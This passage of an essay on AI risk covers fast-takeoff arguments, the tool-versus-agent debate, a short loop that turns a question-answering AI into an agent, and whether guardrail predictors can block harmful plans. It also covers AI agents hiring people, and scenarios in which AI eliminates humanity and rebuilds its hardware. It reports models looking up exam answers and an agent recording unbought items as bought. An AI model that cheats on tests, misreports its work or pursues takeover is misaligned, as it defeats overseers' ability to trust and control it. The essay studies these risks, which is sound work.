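Byrnes's most unusual claim is that little work remains once the method begins to look promising. He estimates that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, so a team of fifteen would need two years at most. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

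The short period that Byrnes estimates begins only when a method stops being irrelevant, so his estimate is less wild than it first sounds. By his definition, this happens when the method does impressive intellectual work that language models cannot do, or when many people come to see it as a path to general intelligence. Getting that far could take decades.

Byrnes's reason is that the new method would not learn by imitation. If people often follow X with Y, a model trained on their text learns to produce Y after X. It picks up a great deal of human ability and becomes useful early, but he thinks it then struggles to go beyond what people already know. A person who hears a baffling remark tries to make sense of it instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language around them can even create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their own sign language.

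Byrnes's analogy for learning without imitation is AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaZero never studied human games. It started with random moves, played against itself, and learned from the results. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, because it has to discover even the simplest tactics. After that, a little more work makes it far better than any human. Its skill never came from human play, so there is no particular reason for its progress to slow at human level.

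A brain-like system would likewise start as a clumsy beginner and have to figure out language and everything else. Byrnes argues that if it could reach an adult's understanding, it could go further with slightly more research and longer training. Its developers could also give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, make it more curious than most people, or copy it and merge what the copies learned.

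One training run might therefore cross both thresholds. For most of the run, language models would outperform the system at everything, so outsiders would have no reason to care about it. Near the end it would become capable of serious intellectual work, and if the training continued it might be superintelligent within the same week. Byrnes considers this the fast end of a range that extends to about two years. He expects a run to last a couple of weeks. That is optimistic, since people take about twenty years to grow up, and even a hundredfold speed-up would shorten that only to about ten weeks.

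The finished system might be unable to answer a question about a subject missing from its training, such as cryptocurrency. Byrnes expects that it would then spend a day reading about cryptocurrency and trying out the code, and end up understanding the subject better than any human expert.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes does not need the AI to improve itself. He explains the difference with a ratio from Bostrom's book:

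rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect language models to reach superintelligence quickly usually think recalcitrance will rise, but AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. If recalcitrance rises tenfold and effort a hundredfold, progress becomes ten times faster. Byrnes thinks a new method could speed up progress just as much with no extra effort, by making improvement ten times easier. The system might later improve itself, but by then it would already be good at nearly everything.

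### What would follow if Byrnes is right

Once the method became known, probably tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. Knowing the location of every giant data centre, and what ran in it, would help a government only slightly, because researchers would do the decisive work by testing small models and putting their papers and code online. Byrnes thinks effective regulation of that work is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also fears that campaigns against language models help the people who worry him most, the researchers working on alternatives, because they can present themselves as the campaigners' allies.

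The public would probably never get to use an earlier version of the system. Companies sell access to language models partly to pay for more chips, but a team that needs only ten chips has little need to earn money. An engineer could do more good by improving the system than by turning it into a product, and the team might also hold back out of caution. Byrnes doubts that there would even be much internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work before, or without, releasing it. Superintelligence might arrive while the developers were still testing.

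Outsiders would then have very little warning. Shortly before superintelligence arrived, the method might look like probabilistic programming does today, a specialised field with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. Outsiders would not see economic upheaval first either. Byrnes said in the 2026 interview that he expected catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job losses.

Safety researchers would have to prepare while the method still seemed unimportant, because they would have no widely used weaker versions to learn from. A group with a large lead and very good secrecy could slow down to run tests, but Byrnes thinks this would realistically gain only months. He is much less sure when any of this might begin, but suggests "probably 5 to 25 years".

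### Why a weaker version should come first

The best-known objection comes from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, and concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. He concludes that someone will build a slightly less capable AI system before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that this earlier system will already transform the economy and the balance of military power.

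Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so people would know something extraordinary was happening. Valuable technologies seldom jump from useless to dominant, because many people try to profit from the early versions. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

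Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because people came to dominate the planet with brains quite similar to those of chimpanzees. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so large gains in that ability could be missed for a long time, whereas AI developers look for such gains every day.

Byrnes concedes that sudden jumps are rare for technologies with great profit potential. He lists a few good ideas that came surprisingly late, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These show that people can overlook something simple, but nobody was spending billions a year to improve suitcases. Nuclear chain reactions, another of his examples, are a closer precedent for a sudden jump, because they released enormous power soon after physicists understood the principle.

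He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had not proved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He argues that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant solution. He grants that companies might have solved the Riemann hypothesis if they had spent billions of dollars on it, as they have on AI, but he isn't certain.

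Christiano's side can also argue that developers can use AI's advantages before it reaches human level. If an early brain-like system could think only as well as a mediocre office worker, its owner could still run it at high speed, make thousands of copies and sell their work, and the world would see the technology coming.

Byrnes replies that progress would be slow only if something kept the system below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments while still letting it do impressive work, and he cannot think what that would be. If researchers did get stuck, he expects them to find the missing tricks in the 100,000 or so neuroscience papers that would suddenly make sense.

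In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the 2026 message board, suggests that early versions of such a system would be inefficient. To match top experts, they might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take years of research. In the meantime, the owners of the largest data centres would be ahead. Greenblatt expects that one of them could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that a simple core does not guarantee quick progress, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet today's systems took many years to develop.

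Byrnes thinks researchers would remove most of the inefficiency while the method was still a toy, because nobody would sit through a year-long training run if a few months of engineering could shorten it. In July 2026 he added that language models' long series of efficiency gains came largely from their dependence on data and compute, and would not recur with a brain-like method. He may be right, but his prediction depends on knowing a good deal about a method that nobody has found.

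### How many insights are missing

Another commenter accepts that the brain's method is fairly simple but asks why that should mean one insight instead of, say, twenty, since the genome has room for twenty. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so a system with half of the insights should be partly intelligent. Researchers might need years to find the rest, and in the meantime the world would have expensive or mediocre versions to study.

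A reply in the same discussion compares the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could likewise have nothing that works until the copy is complete.

Byrnes grants that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well. He argues that few people will notice the bad versions, because they won't do anything impressive that language models can't already do. In the 2026 interview he compared language models to aeroplanes and the new method to a rocket. A heat shield is essential to a spacecraft but does nothing for an aeroplane, and people may similarly dismiss a crucial advance because it doesn't improve language models.

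Greenblatt doubts that the two technologies would stay so separate, because developers could train an early brain-like system partly by imitation, or combine it with a language model, and get useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks this would hold the new system back, just as a student who automatically repeated whatever she heard would understand less. Greenblatt replies that humans also learn from one another's example, and that a machine could do so from far more data.

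Byrnes also argues that a hybrid no better than a language model doesn't count against his estimate, because his 0 to 30 person-years start only when a system does impressive things that language models cannot. But as language models improve, the new method has to achieve more before that period starts, so the remaining distance to superintelligence shrinks almost by definition. The world will also be less like the unprepared one he describes, because by then language models will be doing much of people's work.

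Who finds the method matters to the small-team scenario for the same reason. Byrnes expects human researchers to find it, and says he would hardly care if language models did, because he is concerned with what comes afterwards. But a company that can set a million instances of a language model to work on new learning methods has a much better chance of finding one first than a team of ten people, and it already has the chips to use it.

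AlphaZero is also a weaker analogy than it appears. Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out that a tiny program can predict everything that happens in the world of Go, so a small, fast network is ideal for it. AlphaZero became superhuman by using thousands of specialised chips to play far more games than any person could in a lifetime. A system that must learn business or biology can't generate perfect practice material by playing against itself, and its mistakes may take months to show up.

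Even in Go, programs passed human level less abruptly than the story suggests. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. Greenblatt thinks progress within a single run looks misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers chose the best size of program for each level. Earlier Go programs had also spent many years rising through the ranks of human players.

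How much a factor of 300 would slow anyone down depends on the hardware a human-level system needs. If it needs one gaming card, a small team could rent 300 of them, but if it needs a large data centre, nobody could get 300 of those quickly.

Another objection to the brain analogy is that human brains need years of care and teaching before they can do anything remarkable. An AI that correctly copied the brain's method might therefore achieve little without a long and carefully planned upbringing. Byrnes thinks that existing simulated environments and free access to the internet would probably be enough, at least to make the system capable. Motivated people do teach themselves whole subjects from books, though usually after someone has taught them to talk and read.

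Greenblatt puts the chance of a true basement project at about 3%. By this he means that a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He thinks a less extreme surprise is more likely, and gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden jump will match at least two years of ordinary progress. Large companies would be at least as well placed as small ones to make such a jump.

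Outsiders cannot fully check Byrnes's side of the argument, including his lowest numbers, because he declined in the 2026 interview to describe the learning method he has in mind. He doesn't think the world is ready for it, and if he is right, withholding it is responsible.

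## Whether answering can be kept apart from acting

Anyone who hopes for a superintelligence that only answers questions has to believe that its makers can separate answering from acting and will want to. People who expect a workforce of agents usually doubt at least one of these claims. The two camps were already arguing about this ten years before ChatGPT.

### The tool AI debate

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his objection that the institute assumed a very intelligent machine would be an agent.

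Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of an alternative. He compared two programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some other options, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it in practically all software, so he expected they could build even a very general AI as a tool. It would have no goal of its own, unlike the boxed oracles that other people had studied, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

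*Tools versus agents*, a forum post from the debate that followed, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. By Karnofsky's definitions, an agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would display both and let a person choose.

Yudkowsky replied that explaining the plan to the user sounds harmless but involves a difficult choice. A program can explain a plan in countless ways and needs some rule for picking one. If the rule takes into account the effect on the user, the program is again steering people. He added that users often couldn't judge the plan anyway. If a program recommends a DNA sequence that will supposedly cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. Software can now predict the shape of the resulting protein, but finding out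 whether it cures patients still takes a trial. A commenter on the reprint of Karnofsky's objection imagined a program that works out how to bring peace on earth and reports, "press Enter for achieving peace". Somebody presses Enter, and two years later no humans are left.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for permission. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds, so they would be useless if a person had to approve each one.

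The first popular language models fit Karnofsky's position better. They were far more general than Google Maps, and they did nothing until somebody typed a question. He was also right that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. But programmers can also add the execution step back, which is roughly what the industry did over the next four years.

### What it costs to approve every step

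Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known argument that tool AIs will become agents. Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that agents earn more because no human has to approve each step, and that systems that choose their own data, calculations and experiments become more intelligent than systems that use only what they are given.

If only the economic claim is true, a cautious society could choose tools and accept slower, more expensive work. If the claim about intelligence is also true, the best question-answerer would be an agent, so a society that insisted on tools would also get worse answers.

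A hypothetical programming job with 300 small steps illustrates the economic claim. If a model needs two seconds for each step, it finishes in ten minutes on its own. If a person also spends one minute approving each step, the job takes five hours and ten minutes, and five of those hours are the person's time. The person will probably not be reading very carefully after the first fifty steps.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it worked much like Karnofsky's tool. It replied in text, and the user did everything else. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described a model that moves across tools, asks for less guidance than earlier models and "keeps going until it's done".

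The jobs also became much longer. METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the July 2026 message board, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 it estimated that the best models could complete hour-long tasks about half the time, and that the length of task they could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would reach eight hours by December 2026. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a far larger job, though unusually easy to check.

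Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also changed how he works. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes his account. After the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Cherny noticed that he had done all his coding in a terminal for several weeks, and he uninstalled his code editor. This is only an anecdote, and he is describing his own product.

Tests have changed in the same direction. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how the company Artificial Analysis ranks models. Its main index now includes command-line work and the automation of office tasks, and it lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, three well-known sets of exam questions, as "legacy" tests. The change is not clear-cut, because some older command-line tests are also legacy and the index still includes a difficult question-and-answer exam. Companies may have dropped the old exams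 partly because models had become too good at them.

All this supports Branwen's prediction about what companies would build and sell. It doesn't show how much more an agent earns than a tool of equal ability, or how much of the difference comes from removing human approval. A firm might pay for an agent that works alone for an hour and then waits for somebody to approve the result.

### Whether choosing makes a system more intelligent

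Branwen argues that AI systems can make choices at every level, and that learning to make them improves results at each one. A network can choose which part of its input to look at again and how long to keep calculating. During training, a program can choose which examples to study next or how to design the network. A system with access to the outside world can choose its own experiments. Branwen expects the advantage of learning these choices to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

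The main reason is that a learner gains very little from most data. Suppose a metal part cracks above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. An engineer who tests parts at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand tests to find the limit to within a degree. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only ten, because each result halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen cites a similar theoretical result, that choosing the examples for a simple problem can reduce the number needed to reach an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

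Some data also appear only if a learner seeks them out. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so a recording of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model that learns only from records of their behavior may behave bizarrely once something has gone badly wrong. AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained.

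These are good reasons to let a system choose, but the choices on Branwen's list differ greatly in how much they matter for safety. A network that looks twice at one corner of a picture affects nobody, and AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer. A system could make both kinds of choice and still only answer questions. Only choices that involve the world outside the computer, such as running experiments and searching online, conflict with the idea of an oracle.

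Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed, but it can recommend which data to collect next and explain why, and a person can then collect them. In the metal example, the tool would name ten temperatures, one after another, and an engineer would run the tests. The gain came from choosing the temperatures well, which an answerer can do as well as an agent. The person becomes a serious obstacle only when the work needs thousands of small steps, each of which depends on the last. Much of the claim about intelligence therefore depends on how much human approval slows the work.

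### The same model with and without tools

The most direct evidence comes from developers who give one model the same exam twice, once with tools and once without. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. In April 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date according to the *System Card* (2026). According to the results summary *Humanity's Last Exam*, the model scored 56.8% when it could only reason and 64.7% when it could also search the web, read pages and run programs, a difference of about 200 correct answers.

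DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a larger gain. Its V4 Pro model went from 42.7% to 60.0%, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

Tools helped both models by a useful amount, but they helped the weaker one more, narrowing the gap between the two from 14.1 points to 4.7. If the advantage of acting grew with ability, the stronger model should have gained more, though two models are far too few to establish a trend. DeepSeek does not describe the tools it used, and the two companies may have run the exam differently.

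Part of the gain may come from looking things up, which makes a system better informed but not more intelligent. In the worst case, the system looks up the exam's answers. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every record for signs of cheating, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more cases. The correction is tiny, but undetected cheating could still be inflating the score.

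One system can take many more actions than another and answer questions only slightly more accurately. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a test of 161 questions about scientific images, in which models can run code and inspect the pictures closely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often. Because these are different models, the result doesn't show what either would have scored without tools.

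None of these exams fully settles Branwen's claim, because they all test models after training. His strongest example, AlphaGo, improved by learning from the results of its own moves. The leading language models also learn partly by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success, so even the scores without tools come from systems that practised acting. A question-answerer that had never practised acting might do considerably worse.

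### A loop that turns an answerer into an agent

Suppose somebody does build a pure question-answerer, with no goals and no ability to do anything except reply. A programmer could turn it into an agent with a few lines of ordinary code:

```
goal  = "make the shop's website load faster"
notes = []
repeat:
    answer = ask(goal, notes, "What action would best achieve the goal now?")
    if answer == "nothing more to do": stop
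    result = carry_out(answer)
    notes.add(answer, result)
```

The question-answerer appears only in the line that begins with "answer". On the first pass, it might reply that the best action is to measure how long each page takes to load. The code does this and adds to the notes that the pictures take four seconds. On the next pass, the answerer recommends compressing the pictures, and the code does so. The loop continues until the answerer has nothing more to suggest. If the answerer gives only probabilities, the code can list several actions, ask how likely each is to succeed, and carry out the most likely one.

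Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent this way, even by accident. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world, and they designed the system to have very little of the last two. The loop supplies a goal in the first line and the ability to affect the world through the code that carries out the answers. The notes let the whole system pursue that goal over many steps.

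A person can also do what the code does. A manager who does whatever the oracle recommends and types in the results each evening runs the same loop more slowly. How much this arrangement differs from an agent depends on how often the manager refuses a recommendation and how well he understands what he is refusing.

### Why a safety proof for the answerer doesn't cover the loop

The theorem about Scientist AI covers the predictor but not agents built on it. This limit comes from the argument itself, so a small correction to the proof would not remove it.

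Bengio and colleagues compare a difficult, harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack. A system will reliably find the needle only if it receives a signal that it is getting closer, and training the predictor never provides one. The loop provides that signal at every step, because it queries the predictor for the action that brings the goal nearer and then carries out that action. If the best way to achieve the goal is harmful, even a perfectly honest predictor will lead the loop to it. A theorem about the predictor can't rule this out, because the predictor is working correctly.

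Searching through many plans also makes rare mistakes matter more. Suppose an honest predictor with no hidden aim wrongly judges one harmful plan in a thousand to be safe. Someone who asks about a single plan faces little risk. But if a loop considers 10,000 harmful plans that would achieve its goal, about ten will pass, and the loop will carry out one of them if it scores better than the safe alternatives.

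Small risks also build up over a long job. If each of 1,000 approved actions has an independent 0.01% chance of causing disaster, the whole job has about a 9.5% chance. A guardrail for an agent therefore has to evaluate both single steps and whole plans, which may change as results come in. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI.

### A narrow output can hide a great deal of activity

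The claim that a system only answers questions can describe its output or how it produces that output, and people often mean one while relying on the other. A mathematician might ask a system for a proof and receive only the proof, as they would from an oracle. But the system might have acted as an agent to find it, planning for days, searching the internet, writing programs and running hundreds of copies of itself.

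Answering a question can already involve acting on a small scale. In Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the examiner sees an answer to one question, but Mythos Preview could process up to three million tokens of text to produce it, summarising its own work every 50,000 tokens so that it could continue. The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also had a narrow task, since each only had to submit a short string of text.

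A restricted interface helps protect readers from persuasion by limiting what a system can tell them, but it doesn't limit what the system does before it answers. To limit that, the operator also has to restrict the process, for example by letting the system calculate only from data it already has. Even a web search is partly an action, since it sends text to somebody else's computer. Karnofsky would have allowed a short list of simple, safe actions for collecting data, such as search engine queries.

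The exam scores give a rough idea of how much a ban on all outside activity would reduce performance. It would have lowered Mythos Preview's score by 7.9 points, a loss many people would gladly accept for a much safer system. The loss could be far larger on a problem that nobody has solved, because no website contains the answer. In the invented worlds that ARIA used to test its AI scientist, the only way to learn the rules was to experiment. A person could carry out the experiments on the system's advice, but without any experiments the system would have nothing to reason from.

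### The defence of the oracle

Supporters of oracles can accept most of this and still say that nobody has to write the loop. Societies often forgo automation that would save money. For example, the law requires airliners to carry pilots even though an autopilot does much of the flying. Karnofsky thought that anyone who released a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals would be knowingly ignoring common sense about safety, and he concluded that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that technical solutions are not enough without laws, regulation and international treaties.

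One commenter on Karnofsky's objection thought this hopeless, because people built the atomic bomb as soon as they knew how. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread lasting radioactive contamination. The second commenter admitted that the comparison is weak because building such a bomb takes enormous facilities and political will, while building an agent might take only knowledge and a computer.

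That weakness depends on which part of the agent is hard to get. Anyone can write the loop, so a law against it would be very hard to enforce. But the loop is useless without a very capable answerer. If only a few companies can run one, a government could require them to refuse certain uses and keep records of the rest. Such rules are unlikely to work if the answerer can run on a home computer.

The other defence is that a predictor would be valuable in a world full of agents, because it could check the actions they propose. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The agent may install it only if the predicted consequences fall within safety limits that people have set in advance. This can work without the predictor having goals or taking actions, and without its owner persuading every other company to give up agents.

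Bengio and colleagues add that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, because otherwise the agent could find a harmful plan that the predictor doesn't understand. If Branwen is right that systems that choose their own experiments pull steadily ahead, a predictor that never does so will eventually be too weak to guard them, however honest it is. Its developers could narrow the gap by training each new version on records of what the agents did and discovered. Genewein and colleagues' doubt about learning from somebody else's actions applies to this training, because the records don't show what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. A predictor may need that knowledge less than an agent does, but it needs some of it to judge a plan nobody has tried.

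### What would settle the matter

A good experiment would give two copies of the same untrained network the same amount of compute. One copy would choose its own experiments as it learned. The other would learn only from a fixed collection of data, including the complete records of the first copy's experiments. Both would then face problems whose answers nobody could look up, such as problems set in newly invented worlds, and both could request experiments that a neutral program would carry out. The researchers would repeat this with larger and larger networks.

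If the copy with fixed data kept up, people could have intelligence without agency, and the case for agents would be mainly about money and speed. If it fell behind and the gap widened with size, Branwen would be right, and the most capable systems would have to be agents, at least while they were learning. They might still become oracles afterwards, if their developers could be sure that no goals remained from training.

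The guardrail needs its own test. Researchers could reward an agent for getting harmful plans past a predictor, let it search without a time limit, and count how many plans got through. A predictor that could block harmful plans from agents somewhat more capable than itself would be useful even if nobody agreed to stop building agents.

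## Whether software needs robots to change the physical world

Software can only send signals, so an agent that got a harmful plan past its guardrail would still need a way to carry it out. The same is true of an agent with a good plan for a bridge, because somebody has to pour the concrete. Some people conclude that a superintelligence without robots could do little harm or good. Others point out that it could hire people to do the physical work, since there are billions of them and most work for money.

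### Getting things done without a body

The head of a construction company gets buildings built mostly by signing contracts, sending messages and approving payments. A superintelligence could do all of this from a data centre. It could pay or persuade people, order goods and laboratory services, and operate machines that already take commands over a network, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo.

Karnofsky, who defended tool AI in 2012, later made a broader version of this argument in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He imagines a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they have no bodies on Earth. His argument doesn't require AI systems to be cleverer than people, because enough human-level systems could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

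The people on Earth could refuse to help if they knew who was asking and why, but workers often don't know. Someone who delivers a parcel or repairs a pump sees one small part of a project and has little reason to ask about the rest.

### AI systems that hire people

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people. An agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays when the person has finished. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a joke. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) takes it more seriously and compares it to the services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. RentAHuman sells software physical work rather than help with recognizing images.

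RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and more than 776,000 by the time JURIST published *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). These are the site's own figures, and registrations are a poor measure of work done. The tasks were small, such as checking that a shop exists at a certain address or holding up a sign for a photograph.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, began with a vending machine in Anthropic's office. In April 2026 it opened a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs signed the lease, and Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. According to blooloop, Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire.

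Luna later decided to fire one of its workers. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and had been warned repeatedly. But Luna did so only after Andon Labs prompted it to compare the worker's record with its own staff handbook, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Another employee told Pirate Wires that his manager was "a damn near non-entity" (*The first human fired by AI*, 2026). He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money.

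The company's café in Stockholm has similar troubles. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. In another of the company's tests, an agent buying supplies for a conference lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before.

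These agents could already get people to do physical work. The agents failed at remembering, planning and noticing what was in the kitchen, which a superintelligence would by definition do well. A much more capable system could therefore probably achieve more through hired workers than these cases suggest. The cases also make present agents look more independent than they are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay.

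Hiring a barista is also much easier than gaining control of something important. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that persuasion achieves little where an organisation requires several people to approve a step independently. A system that persuaded one of them would still need the others. Careless institutions are less well protected, and a system that can hold a million conversations at once can search for them.

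### What a system would lose without people

The strongest argument that a superintelligence would need robots is that without them it would depend on people to keep it running. Data centres need electricity, and power grids need people to repair lines and replace transformers. Chips wear out, and the factories that make new ones depend on thousands of skilled workers and suppliers. A superintelligence that got rid of people would soon lose its power and spare parts. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes this objection as the claim that wiping out humanity would be a "murder-suicide". A system with long-term goals would have good reason to avoid that.

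Byrnes replies that, with very little preparation, AI systems could wipe out humans and then rebuild what they needed. If one gaming card can run a human-level mind, as he estimates, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of them, and the AI systems would not need a new chip factory straight away. They would need one place with working power, perhaps from solar panels, and enough machines there to start making more.

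Whether this works depends on whether the system can rebuild its hardware before too much of it fails. Suppose a tenth of the chips failed every year. After ten years about 35% would still work, so a large stock would last a decade or more. Power is more urgent, since a grid without staff might fail within days or weeks, though solar panels last for decades. The hardest part is getting the first robots to do the work. A system that started with the robots of late 2026 would have to do delicate repairs with machines that struggle to insert a key or plug in a charger.

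Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn to control unfamiliar robots as quickly as people do. If so, today's robots are clumsy mostly because of their software. But Tesla lists the hands themselves among the remaining problems with its Optimus robot, and software cannot repair a broken finger. A superintelligence could design a better hand, but people or machines would still have to build it.

Byrnes also describes a slower scenario in which the problem never arises because people build the robots first. AI systems gain influence while they are still useful, and people spend a few decades making more chips and robots for ordinary commercial reasons. Eventually machines run the grid and the factories, and people are no longer necessary. This scenario requires no hasty rebuilding, and every step before the last could be profitable for somebody.

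It might not take decades. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, imagines governments converting car factories to make robots, as they converted factories to military production in wartime. Superintelligences in a data centre would control the robots' welding and assembly. Until there were enough robots, unskilled workers could do the building while a superintelligence coached them by phone.

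The growth rate of robot production matters more than the starting point. Humanoid shipments almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. If makers produced 50,000 humanoids in one year and output kept quadrupling every year, they would make 12.8 million a year four years later. Few industries grow that fast for long, but the small number of robots today is only weak evidence of how many there would be a few years into an industrial race.

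A system that depends on human labour has a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate danger from extinction. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back, and this would not require robots.

### A drug that still has to wait

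The other limit on software is time, because many physical processes can't be sped up. For example, Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. On 9 September 2026, it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

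A more intelligent system would not have shortened the drug's trials much, because researchers have to wait to see how the disease progresses in patients. Suppose a drug takes two years to find and eight to test. An AI that found it in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to eight.

Intelligence can help more by choosing better candidates. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials works, a system that raised this to five in ten would yield five times as many useful drugs from the same number of trials. Medicine would improve enormously, but each drug would still take eight years to test, so the first results would arrive only slightly sooner.

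### Coaching people who lack the skill

Kokotajlo's idea of coached workers depends on good instructions being able to replace training. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory and randomly gave some of them help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of tasks.

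This is the best available evidence that knowing what to do differs from being able to do it. A model can explain how to handle a sample, but it cannot supply the manual skill, and a novice who makes a mistake may not notice it and so may not report it to the model.

The trial is weak evidence about superintelligence, though. Its models date from mid-2025 and are far behind those of late 2026. The trial could also have missed a fairly large benefit, because with two equal groups and a task that about half of people complete, completion rates would have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A model that watched through a camera and corrected each movement might do much better than one that answered typed questions, but the trial did not test that.

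### How much extra intelligence speeds things up

In a November 2026 paper, Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, used a simulation to estimate how much faster a more intelligent solver finishes when every idea needs a test.

The solver faces 100 ideas that might improve its situation. Whether one of them helps can depend on which others the solver has already adopted, and some become available only after it has confirmed earlier ones. In the harder versions, the list also contains 900 useless ideas. The solver repeats the same steps:

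1. It picks an idea. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random.
2. It pays for a test, which costs 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one.
3. If the idea helps, the solver adopts it, which may make new ideas available. If not, the time is lost.

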